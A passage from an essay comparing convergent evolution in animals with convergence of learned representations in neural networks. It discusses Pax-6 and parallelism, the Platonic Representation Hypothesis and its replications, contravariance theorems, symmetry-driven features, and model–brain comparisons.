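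Alberch and Gale's experiments met half of this standard. They showed that development biases which variants are available, but they did not measure whether the disfavoured variants would have done any better.

### A control gene older than the eyes

Eyes seem to be a much harder case for Gould, but he could reply by pointing to the control gene *Pax-6*. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group in Basel activated the mouse version of the gene in fruit flies, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. Mice and flies inherited the gene from a common ancestor and it does the same job in both, which suggests that their eyes are less independent than they look. Biologists use the term *deep homology* for developmental machinery that very distant relatives inherited from a common ancestor, even when the structures it builds evolved separately.

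The extra eyes, however, were fly eyes, with the many small facets of a compound eye, although the gene came from an animal with camera eyes. *Pax-6* started eye development, and the fly's other genes determined the kind of eye. Powell and Mariscal conclude that *Pax-6* does not cause the particular features that make biologists call two eyes convergent, such as the arrangement of lens and retina. For eyes to count as a Gouldian repetition, someone would have to show that the inherited machinery steered lineages towards those features and could easily have been different.

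The light-sensitive cells are a more serious worry, because the common ancestor of all bilaterally symmetrical animals probably had both main types. On some accounts, all such cells trace back to a single origin in photosynthetic bacteria. If that origin was a fluke, most possible histories of life would contain no eyes. Powell and Mariscal reply that something that happened once need not have been unlikely, and they leave the question open. But they think complex eyes would evolve again if light-sensitive cells were present. Light is almost everywhere, the laws of optics are the same for every animal, and different lineages have made transparent lenses from quite different proteins. They count camera eyes among the strongest evidence against Gould, but they don't consider that evidence decisive.

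I find the distinction between starting a process and shaping its result hard to resist here.

 But it depends on how close to the finished trait an inherited cause has to be before it counts, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Drawing the line between parallelism and convergence

Any two animals with a similar trait also share some inherited genes, so shared genes alone can't make the similarity a case of parallelism. Critics have concluded that parallelism and convergence differ only in degree. In *Reading the Book of Life*, Powell (2008) argues that they differ in kind. On his account, lineages evolve in parallel when they inherited the developmental causes that directly produce the similar trait. Shared causes earlier in the causal chain, such as master control genes, do not count.

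He separates direct causes from deeper ones with an idea called screening off, which philosophers usually define in terms of probability. A near cause N screens off a deeper cause D from a trait T when

P(T | N, D) = P(T | N) ≠ P(T | D)

Once we know that the near cause N is present, learning about the deeper cause D does not change the probability of the trait. Knowing only about D gives a different probability. For a camera eye, N might be the late-acting genes and tissues that form the lens and retina, and D might be *Pax-6*. If N is present, a camera eye will form regardless of what started the process. If we know only that *Pax-6* is active, the eye could be a camera eye or a compound one. We therefore leave *Pax-6* out of the comparison, and the eyes of octopuses and humans count as convergent to the extent that their late-acting causes differ. Crustacean maxillipeds count as parallel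 because the lineages inherited the pathway that turns a leg into a feeding limb.

It is hard to decide which stage of development should count, because each stage tends to screen off the ones before it. If only the last stage counts, almost nothing will be parallel, since even close relatives may differ slightly there. Powell later proposed a different criterion, based on whether the shared causes are specific to the trait. As García Aguilar (2018) describes it in *El paralelismo y la especificidad causal en el desarrollo tardío*, parallel traits are similar because of inherited components in late development that are causally specific to those traits. She thinks this is the right direction, but that the account of specific causes Powell borrowed from the philosopher Kenneth Waters does not suit the purpose.

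Pearce (2012), in *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution*, argues that two recent attempts to distinguish sharply between convergence and parallelism fail, and that biologists can accept borderline cases. He defends a clarified version of Gould's approach, which separates the finished trait from the mechanism that builds it, so a trait can be new in each lineage even though the mechanism is old. *What is parallelism?* is less optimistic, finding problems with all four criteria it reviews.

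Pearce's position seems more workable for judging evidence. Two lineages can inherit a little of a mechanism or nearly all of it, and the more they inherited, the less the second lineage adds to the evidence from the first. The eyes of octopuses and humans therefore need not be classed as wholly inherited or wholly independent.

### Relatedness and shared mechanisms

Biologists often don't know how a trait develops, so they assume that close relatives probably used the same mechanism and distant relatives probably used different ones. In 2008 the biologists Jeff Arendt and David Reznick reviewed the genetic evidence and found that this assumption fails in both directions. On Florida's Gulf coast, a change in *Mc1r* contributes to the pale coats of beach mice, but mice of the same species on the Atlantic coast became pale without that change. Meanwhile, changes to *Mc1r* affect colour in animals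 as distantly related as mice, birds and lizards.

Arendt and Reznick concluded that convergence and parallelism are a false dichotomy and that biologists should call both convergence. Losos adopts their usage. But their evidence is a stronger argument against using relatedness as a shortcut than against the distinction itself. Someone who defines parallelism by mechanism, as Powell and Pearce do, can say that the two groups of beach mice converged by different routes. A shared gene also doesn't always mean a shared pathway, because *Mc1r* can work with different networks of other genes in different animals.

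The finding also affects how strongly Ord and Summers's survey supports Gould. The survey found fewer reports of repeated evolution among more distant relatives, as Gould would have expected. But close relatives also tend to have similar habits and live in similar places, so they may face the same selection pressures more often. Without information about mechanisms, we can't tell from the survey how much of the decline is due to inherited development.

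### Repeatable within a body plan

The replay claim is easiest to reconcile with the evidence of repetition if evolution is what Powell and Mariscal describe as a mixed system. In such a system, outcomes are repeatable among lineages with the same body plan, but which body plans exist depends on accidents. Evolution would therefore produce familiar forms if replayed from a recent point, but not from the Cambrian.

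On several Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards have separately evolved similar sets of specialists, including long-legged species that run fast in open habitats and short-legged ones that manoeuvre along branches. Losos and his colleagues, who studied these lizards, and the philosopher John Beatty saw this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal disagree because, although the sea kept the populations apart, all of them started out as *Anolis* lizards with very similar development. On their view, we can learn from the islands how anoles evolve after they arrive, but not whether anoles would have evolved at all.

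For the lizards, the shared developmental cause was still a presumption when Powell and Mariscal wrote. It is better documented in sticklebacks, small fish whose populations in isolated glacial lakes repeatedly lost much of their pelvic armour through changes that switched off the same inherited gene, *Pitx1*. The outcome is quite predictable for sticklebacks, but only because they already had the gene and the armour.

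Counting repetitions is therefore a poor way to settle the dispute. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but this could happen only because ants already existed. Conway Morris and McGhee both list such cases alongside cases that depend only on physics, which Powell and Mariscal call the lumping problem. In *What does convergent evolution mean?*, Stayton (2015) similarly objects that researchers have drawn conclusions about the limits on evolution while defining and measuring convergence inconsistently.

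Powell and Mariscal would judge each case by how precisely biologists describe the trait, how independent the developmental pathways were, and how common the necessary conditions are. Precision matters because vague descriptions make convergence easy to find. McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmers on Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Gould could agree that they would be streamlined, but the evidence for any closer resemblance is thin. Squid are streamlined too, but apart from their eyes they look little like dolphins, and the full dolphin shape has evolved only among vertebrates. So ichthyosaurs and dolphins, the textbook example of convergence, are weak evidence of what swimmers with a different body plan would look like.

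One case of convergence between distant lineages can tell us more than many cases among close relatives. Insects have evolved drum-like ears more than 20 times, on their bodies, legs and wings. Vertebrates evolved a structurally similar ear using radically different developmental machinery. That one match across body plans is better evidence about the physics of hearing than another insect ear would be. Similarly, a feature that turned up in every convolutional network and in no other kind might reflect the architecture those networks share.

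McConwell and Currie apply this approach to colour vision and think the result favours Gould. The ancestors of mammals had four colour pigments in their eyes, and early mammals lost two of them while they were nocturnal. Some primates later evolved a third, as did some marsupials, including the quokka, a small relative of wallabies. Biologists often suggest that the third pigment helped primates find fruit, but quokkas eat grass, leaves and shrubs, and there is no sign that their ancestors ate fruit. Because the animals' environments differed but their developmental resources were similar, McConwell and Currie attribute much of the match to what mammals inherited. They contrast this with cuttlefish, which appear to be colour-blind despite their elaborate camouflage and light-based signals. Colour vision would presumably be useful to cuttlefish, so perhaps they lack the inherited machinery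 to evolve it.

McConwell and Currie acknowledge that the cuttlefish part of the argument is speculative. They also note that primates and marsupials seem to have got their third pigment from different genes, so the two groups share only the wider developmental network. Some wallabies have similar ancestry to quokkas and live in much the same way, yet have only two pigments. Inherited development may explain why a third pigment could evolve in both groups, but it doesn't explain why the quokka has one and those wallabies don't.

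## The claim that networks converge because the world and the task leave few solutions

Under the optima reading, separately trained neural networks agree because the world and the task leave few good ways to represent the data. As with animals, the hard part is showing that other solutions would fail. Researchers have looked for evidence in measurements of how closely very different models agree and, more recently, in theorems about hard tasks.

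### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT made the best-known case for this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In their account, events in the world produce many kinds of record, such as photographs and written descriptions. A model that learns from only one kind is like the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see shadows on a wall but never the objects that cast them. Huh and colleagues think that as models get larger and train on more varied data and tasks, they all move towards the same representation of the underlying events, a statistical model of how likely those events are and which of them tend to occur together.

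Testing this meant comparing vision models with language models, which take different inputs and have different numbers of units. Huh and colleagues got round the problem by comparing which items each model treats as similar. They took captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and recorded the vector that each model produced. For each image–caption pair i, they listed the k images closest to that image and the k captions closest to that caption. The score for the pair is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

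s(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_caption(i)| / k

The alignment of the two models is the average of these scores. It would be 1 if the models agreed on every neighbour. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. This overlap is far above chance but far below what a shared representation would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

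The similarity is clearer among models of the same kind. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were similar to one another, while the weak ones varied. They also cite an experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a single learned layer. The combined network performed well, even when the two classifiers had learned from different sets of photographs. Other researchers later connected a vision model to a language model with one linear layer. Because the connecting layer has to learn from examples, its success shows only that one model's information can be translated into the other's terms. The two models might still arrange that information quite differently.

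### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that every task rules out some representations, so the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations will work. For example, a network could use overall brightness alone to tell day from night, but it would need more than that to also name animals and read road signs. They regard next-word prediction as many tasks combined, so they expect it to constrain language models heavily.

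Capacity is another reason to expect larger models to converge. If there is a best representation, small models may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Larger models are more likely to be able to express it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists, which is close to what the optima reading has to prove.

Greater capacity could also make models less alike, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways, some of them needlessly complicated. To explain why large models converge anyway, Huh and colleagues add a third reason: deep networks tend to find simple fits, and this tendency strengthens as they grow. But this tendency is a property of the learner, since the complicated fits would match the training data just as well. Networks avoid those fits because of how engineers build and train them. A biologist would compare this to a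 bias in development, so it belongs to the constraint reading.

Huh and colleagues note that the laws of nature may themselves be simple. If so, a learner biased towards simplicity would be more likely to find a representation that reflects them. But laws that seem simple to a physicist may not be simple for a neural network to represent, and two networks with the same bias could agree on a simple representation that is wrong.

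### A world in which agreement is guaranteed

The paper also contains a mathematical argument that different kinds of data can lead to the same representation. It imagines a world made of separate events, some of which tend to happen close together in time. A model sees records of these events and learns to distinguish pairs of records that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. This is called contrastive learning. For a model f that does it perfectly, the similarity between two records a and b is

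⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information. It is positive for records that occur together more often than chance would predict.

If each event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, the images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The formula then gives the same similarities for both, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same structure without training on each other's data.

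*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the one-to-one assumption makes the shared statistics identical from the start. I think the objection is right about how much the proof establishes. The proof shows that a certain kind of learner would recover the shared statistics, but it assumes that images and text have the same statistics, which is the main point in dispute. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only under this assumption. Words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no photograph conveys a belief in freedom of speech. For such cases they suggest a weaker version, in which two models align only as far as their data overlap and their capacities allow.

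The best real-world example in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is colour. The paper compares two arrangements of colours, one based on how often they occur together in photographs and the other derived from language models trained on text. Both roughly match how similar the colours look to people. Colour may be a favourable case, however, because common colour words correspond fairly directly to things a camera records.

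*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever generates their data, from a more ambitious one, that they recover the structure of reality itself. Agreement between models could support the modest reading without supporting the ambitious one, and the measurements so far are relevant mainly to the modest reading.

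### How the measurements held up

Two papers from 2026 repeated the vision–language comparison and found less convergence than the original results suggested, though they disagree about what remains.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the overall arrangement of items in two models. It gives unrelated representations a positive score that grows with the ratio of width to the number of items tested, which went as high as 8 in their study. Another cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high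 score is more likely to occur by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what score chance alone would produce. They set the zero point at a threshold τ that chance scores exceed no more than 5% of the time, and rescaled the observed score s as

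s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If the raw score were 0.50 and the threshold 0.40, for instance, the corrected score would be about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation remained about 0.85 after correction. They concluded that models become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between those items or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

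In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that a vision model and a language model agree in detail even on which items are most alike. A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only two cars, and both models will then match one with the other, however differently they represent cars. With a million pictures, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one that names the same make.

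Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so larger collections do not eliminate agreement in general.

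The vision–language agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, so this shows only that the models group items into similar broad categories. Gröger's result may also reflect agreement about broad categories rather than close neighbours, because ten neighbours among 1,024 items is also about 1%.

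The link between language models' ability and their alignment with vision models also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. On benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not continue the old trend, and the original straight line predicted their alignment worse than guessing their average would have. On two measures closer to ordinary language prediction, the trend partly continued. These comparisons all used the same family of vision models, so they don't show whether alignment would keep rising if language and vision models improved together.

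A defender of the hypothesis could attribute the gap to captions that leave out too much of the picture, and this does explain part of it. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions produced closer agreement. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this with longer captions, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. Beyond that length, agreement about the full ordering of distances was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The rest of the gap seems to come from how each kind of model organizes the information it has. Koepke and colleagues compare this to different species living in different perceptual worlds, an objection that others have developed further.

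The comparison supports the optima reading less than the hypothesis suggests. The strongest agreement is between models that share a kind of data and often a design as well. One of Koepke's same-kind pairs was two sizes of the same language model, whose agreement can be explained without appealing to the structure of reality. Across vision and language, where shared construction explains less, only the coarse agreement remains. It must still have some shared cause, which could reasonably be the structure of the world or the fact that people chose both the pictures and the words. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) similarly found evidence of convergence, with limits that came from the models' architecture, in networks that learn to predict how an environment will change.

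### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The first of Huh's reasons had already appeared in neuroscience. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021; journal version 2024), Cao and Yamins call it the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions falls as the task gets harder. When there are fewer solutions, any two of them are likely to be more similar.

Part of the principle follows from logic. If one task includes another and adds requirements, any network that solves the larger task also solves the smaller one, so the larger task cannot have more solutions. But those fewer solutions are not necessarily more alike, since two very different networks might both meet the added requirements while every network between them fails. The principle also compares solutions of a fixed size. A bigger network could add redundant parts and solve a hard task in many more ways.

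Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this informal principle into theorems. They cite an experiment that fits the principle, using recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time. On harder tasks, networks from different starting points developed more similar patterns of activity, though their weights became more different. If that holds generally, a task's difficulty constrains what a network computes more than which parameters it uses.

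### From similar layers to matching units

The theorems concern networks in which each layer forms weighted sums and then applies a nonlinearity to every sum separately:

z_ℓ = W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ,  h_ℓ = φ(z_ℓ)

Here ℓ is the layer number, h_(ℓ−1) is the previous layer's output, W and b are parameters, and φ is the nonlinearity. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Yamins and Nayebi also cover softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU.

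Two networks A and B are *weakly aligned* at a layer if one fixed linear map, plus a constant shift, turns A's sums into B's for every input:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

The map must also send different activations to different outputs, so that it loses no information. The networks are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one to one, up to rescaling. Li and colleagues looked for something like strong alignment in 2015 when they paired single units across networks. Their predictions from weighted combinations of units tested something closer to weak alignment.

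Weak alignment looks much easier to achieve. Suppose a layer of A has two units with values z₁ and z₂, and the corresponding layer of B has two units with values z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map converts one pair into the other, so the layers are weakly aligned, but no unit in A matches a unit in B.

The ReLU changes this because each unit's output now bends where the unit switches on or off. On a graph with z₁ and z₂ as its axes, A's units switch along the axes, where z₁ or z₂ is zero, and B's units switch along the diagonals. A weighted sum of a network's outputs can bend only where its units do, so no linear map can move the bends. If both networks make use of their bends, they therefore cannot be weakly aligned at the next layer. It follows that two networks that are weakly aligned at both a layer and the next one must have their bends in the same places, so their units must match.

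This works only for units whose bends affect the network's output, which Yamins and Nayebi call *used* axes. A ReLU unit is used if the inputs take it both above and below zero and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. A unit that is always positive has no bend because it acts as a linear function.

The next step connects used units to difficulty. Yamins and Nayebi define m(ε) as the smallest number of used units that this layer can have in any network of the same general design that reduces its loss to ε or less. If A reaches that loss and has d units in the layer, and the two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then

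share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m(ε) / d

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and any network of that design must use at least 600 of them to reach the required loss. Then at least 60% of A's units have a match in B. If the minimum were 50 units, the theorem would guarantee matches for only 5%, though the actual share could be higher.

Trained networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version of their theorem. This version subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch between the two networks. The penalty also depends on a constant that they have not yet calculated for any real design, so we cannot yet use the theorem to predict how many units two real networks should share.

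### How agreement spreads backwards

As stated so far, the theorem assumes that the networks already resemble each other at two neighbouring layers, which is a large part of what needed explaining. A further result removes most of this assumption. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, and the layers before it are *minimal* (roughly, no unit is redundant and each computes something distinct), then all those earlier layers are strongly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

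The proof works backwards from the last layer, where both networks produce the same values up to a linear map. Each network builds these values by adding together the nonlinear outputs of the layer before. In a minimal network, almost always only one set of units could produce those values, so the two networks must have the same units at that earlier layer. The argument then repeats one layer further back. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible parameters, so a network with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being one.

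The name comes from an experiment by Thobani and colleagues on image classifiers similar to AlexNet, trained from different starting points. Before each nonlinearity, the networks were close to being weakly aligned. They became less aligned after it, then more aligned again at the next layer's weighted sums. This fits the theory, since the nonlinearity would not make the networks less aligned if its bends made no difference. It might also help explain why Li and colleagues found so little agreement in deeper layers, if they compared units after the nonlinearity.

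In real networks, the last layers match only approximately, and small errors there can grow as they are traced back toward the input. Each layer can multiply the mismatch by a factor L, and the guarantee depends on the square of the product of these factors. If L were 2 at each of five layers, the error term would grow 1,024-fold. The guarantee could therefore be useful near the output but worthless near the input, so the theorem may not explain why edge detectors, the best-known example of convergence, recur in the early layers.

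### What the theorems assume

Matching at the last layer is a stronger condition than having equal accuracy. Li's four networks had almost the same accuracy but could have made different mistakes. The theorem requires that one network's final values determine the other's across all inputs, including those that both get wrong.

Yamins and Nayebi flag minimality more clearly than their other assumptions. Modern networks have far more parameters than they seem to need, and networks with spare units could solve the same task in different ways. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m(ε) should be compared with the width of a layer, not the total number of parameters, and that many layers are not very wide for what they have to do. They also note that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This is plausible, but nobody has measured m(ε) for a large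 model. Yamins and Nayebi suggest measuring it by removing units, or retraining with narrower layers, until performance drops.

The exceptional cases could also arise in training even though they have zero volume, because gradient descent does not pick parameters at random and could favour them. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason to think it does, but they leave the question open.

The two networks must also have corresponding layers and the same type of nonlinearity, although their depths and widths can differ. For transformers, the design behind most current language models, Yamins and Nayebi find that units should match inside the processing blocks. But they can prove only weak alignment in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from block to block, so a search for matching units there could fail even if the theory is right.

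These assumptions make the constraint reading relevant again. m(ε) is defined for networks of a given design, so it measures how hard the task is for that design. Units match because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which was an engineer's decision. The theorems describe something close to the mixed system that Powell and Mariscal proposed for evolution, where outcomes are repeatable within a body plan. A hard enough task may leave essentially one minimal solution for a given design, but a different design might have a different solution.

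This limits what we can learn about the world from the theorems, which take the inputs and the required output as given. Suppose every photograph of a horse in a training set carried the same photographer's watermark, and the labels were too hard to predict without using it. All minimal solutions would then contain the same watermark detector. They would agree because few solutions worked, as in the optima reading, but the problem they solved would be an artifact of those photographs. To infer the structure of reality from the scarcity of solutions, we would also need to show that the task depends on that structure.

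Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their results from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Contravariance is about two solutions to the same task, whereas Huh and colleagues compare solutions to different tasks that arise from the same world. Solutions to different tasks agree much less, and the explanation for their agreement is still mostly empirical. The theorems therefore do not prove the hypothesis, though Yamins and Nayebi hope that similar methods could be applied to it.

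### Networks and brains

Agreement between similarly built networks may be weak evidence about the world, but agreement between very different systems should be stronger evidence. Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024) apply this reasoning to the brain in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*. Neurons respond selectively to many things, and it is often unclear what function this selectivity serves. Simony and colleagues argue that when an artificial network develops the same selectivity, a shared function is a better explanation than shared construction, because the two systems are otherwise so different. The match between insect and vertebrate ears was informative about hearing for the same reason.

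Researchers usually make such comparisons by recording activity in an animal's or person's brain and trying to predict it from a weighted combination of a network's units. Yamins and Nayebi review more than a decade of this work. Networks that do better at their own tasks generally predict brain activity better too, and their early layers often match early visual areas while later layers match later ones. But they note that untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Some of the likeness is therefore present before training.

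Shen and colleagues compared 630 models with brain scans, in one of the largest studies of this kind. The vision models processed the photographs that people had looked at in the scanner, and the language models processed captions that people had written for those photographs. The vision models had from about 1.3 million to 1 billion parameters, and the language models had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Shen and colleagues used CKA to compare the models' layers with different brain regions, which produced 60 million measurements.

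Likeness to the brain correlates with benchmark performance at 0.89 for language models and with image classification accuracy at 0.53 for vision models. A straight-line relationship therefore accounts for about 79% of the variation in brain likeness among language models, but only about 28% among vision models. Transformers were slightly more brain-like than convolutional networks with the same accuracy, which suggests that architecture has some effect.

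Shen and colleagues think the correlation is stronger for language models because language requires more abstract operations. Model width alone could also produce some of the correlation, unless the scores are corrected for it. Gröger and colleagues showed that uncorrected CKA scores rise with a model's width, and larger language models tend to be both wider and better at benchmarks.

This is worth checking because the language models were more similar to the brain overall than the vision models were, even though the people in the scanner were looking at pictures. Shen and colleagues suggest that language models capture general-purpose computations that many parts of the brain use. They may be right, but the language models in the study were also much larger, which could explain the difference.

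They also followed two families of models through training, and report that the models became more brain-like before their benchmark performance improved. They suggest that brain-like representations may therefore be a necessary step towards higher ability. The order alone cannot establish that. A network could learn broad regularities early, such as which things tend to appear together, and these could make it more brain-like without being what later improves its scores. Testing whether the step is necessary would require preventing a network from becoming brain-like and seeing whether it could still learn the task.

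## The claim that networks converge because they are built alike and trained on human-made data

Networks might also converge because engineers reuse a few designs and train them on photographs and text that people made. Some explanations of convergence start from how the networks are built, and others from the conditions in which they learn. The most precise argument about construction concerns symmetry.

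### Shifts along a ring

A network is *invariant* to a transformation if transforming the input does not change the output. For example, a cat detector should respond equally to a cat on the left of a picture and the same cat on the right. A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as all the rotations of a wheel, in which any two combine to make another and each has one that undoes it. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that if certain kinds of network are invariant to a group, their weights must be that group's Fourier features. For shifts around a ring, these features are waves of different frequencies.

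Imagine d light sensors in a ring, with readings x₀, x₁ and so on. A unit multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results:

s = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_(d−1)x_(d−1)

The theorem uses complex numbers as weights. A complex number behaves like an arrow with a length and a direction, and multiplying it by a number of length 1 only turns the arrow. Suppose the unit's output depends only on the length of s. If the unit is invariant to shifts, that length must stay the same when any pattern of light moves one place round the ring.

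Moving the pattern one way has the same effect on s as moving the weights the other way. The original weights and the shifted weights must therefore give sums of equal length for every pattern. In particular, any pattern that gives zero with one set must give zero with the other, which is possible only if one set is a multiple of the other. This multiple, u, has length 1 because both sets contain the same weights in a different order. So each weight is u times the one before it:

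w_(g+1) = u w_g

After d steps we are back at the first weight, so u^d = 1. On the way round, the arrows must make a whole number of turns, k, which gives

w_g = w₀ e^(2πikg/d)

This is a wave that repeats k times around the ring. With four sensors and k = 1, the weights could be 1, i, −1 and −i. Readings of 5, 2, 1 and 0 then give s = 4 + 2i. If the pattern moves one place, the readings are 0, 5, 2 and 1, and s = −2 + 4i. The arrow has turned, but its length is still √20.

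This derivation doesn't depend on what the sensors detected, so two invariant units would both have wave-shaped weights even if they had learned from entirely different patterns of light. Their frequencies might differ, and a unit with k = 0 just measures total brightness. But if a layer has d such units whose weights are all at right angles to one another, each frequency appears exactly once, so any two such layers contain the same features.

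Marchetti and colleagues also trained small networks to be invariant. They generated random signals, transformed a copy of each, and rewarded the network for giving the same output for the signal and its copy, and for keeping its weights at right angles. They could work out how the transformations combine from the trained weights, usually even with a fair amount of noise added to the signals. Because the signals were random, the networks did not need pictures to learn these features.

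This may be weaker support for the constraint reading than it looks, because the invariance can have more than one source. An engineer can build it in or choose an objective that rewards it, but the data can also make it worth learning, since cats, for example, appear in all parts of photographs. *Symmetry and Universality*, the abstract of a talk on this theory, attributes convergence between networks to the symmetries of natural data. If that is right, the shared features partly reflect a fact about the world.

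### Where edge detectors get their shape

A Fourier wave runs across the whole input, whereas an edge detector responds to a short piece of a wave in one small patch. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover such localised features. The theory also requires complex-valued weights, which few practical networks have.

The theorem explains even less about convolutional networks, whose shared filters build in shift symmetry. If such a network sums a filter's responses over all positions, the total stays the same when the picture shifts, apart from effects at the borders. This is true of any filter, so the symmetry does not determine the filter's shape. The theorem's conditions exclude this case because they require later layers to give each first-layer unit a different weight.

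Removing the convolutional design can show what else shapes the filters. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained networks in which each of 100 hidden units received every pixel and shared no weights with the others. The networks had to distinguish two kinds of random image, one of which varied more rapidly from place to place. The images had sharp edges and were shift-symmetric, meaning that any pattern was equally likely to appear anywhere. About half the units developed filters that covered only a small region, and the others learned waves that spread across the image.

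Ingrosso and Goldt then made a blurrier set of images with the same shift symmetry and the same correlations between pairs of pixels, but without the sharp edges. This time the units learned only waves. To measure the difference, they used the ratio

Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)²

which is 1 if a unit's weight is all on one pixel and 1/784 if it is spread evenly over a 28-by-28 image. The ratio rose during training for the localised units but stayed near zero for every unit that learned from the blurry images.

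Shift symmetry can explain the waves, but localised filters also require sharp edges in the images. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the localised filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network. This makes it less likely that networks learn local filters only because engineers restrict them to small patches.

A network's design still affects how easily it learns such filters. According to Ingrosso and Goldt, fully connected networks had previously failed to learn them from classification tasks without specially designed constraints. One of their training sets contained 40 million images of only 20 by 20 pixels. They also used random textures instead of photographs, so their result explains why filters become local better than it explains why filters in image networks also respond to particular angles.

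### The circle of months

Symmetry in the data can produce waves without any symmetry in the network. Language models represent the months of the year as points on a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how often words appear together. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December.

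The months therefore behave like a ring of twelve sensors, and the statistics stay roughly the same if every month moves one place along. Karkada and colleagues prove that certain word-embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each word from the words near it, will then represent month m with coordinates proportional to

( cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12) )

With k = 1, the twelve months lie on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends this theory to other symmetries. In the paper's test on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text, the months' predicted and actual positions had an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. With the months' labels shuffled, the average similarity was 0.35.

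Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months could survive even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain this by a hidden variable that shapes the word statistics. For months, it could be the time of year, which would also affect how often people write about snow or harvests. The waves are the same as those on the ring of sensors, but here they come from the text, so finding them in two networks doesn't show that the networks' design produced them.

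### A preference for simple features

Very different architectures can also share a bias. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to compute two unrelated properties of its input, one simple enough to compute with a weighted sum and the other much more complicated. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, but the simple property explained more than half the variation in its last hidden layer, while the complicated one explained about 5%. Transformers and convolutional networks have similar biases.

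Similarity scores can therefore be high mainly because two networks represent the same simple features, and they can be low even when two networks do the same thing. In one comparison, networks trained only on complicated tasks scored as less similar to one another than to networks trained on simple tasks with the same inputs. According to Lampinen and colleagues, this bias arises partly because networks learn simple features first, and partly because they can represent complicated features in several ways that no linear map can convert into one another. They suggest the bias may help explain why different architectures match brain activity about equally well.

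### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet light but not red. An animal's Umwelt depends on its senses, body, goals and energy supply as well as its environment. A network has an Umwelt too, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective. According to the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, two systems share representations where these conditions overlap.

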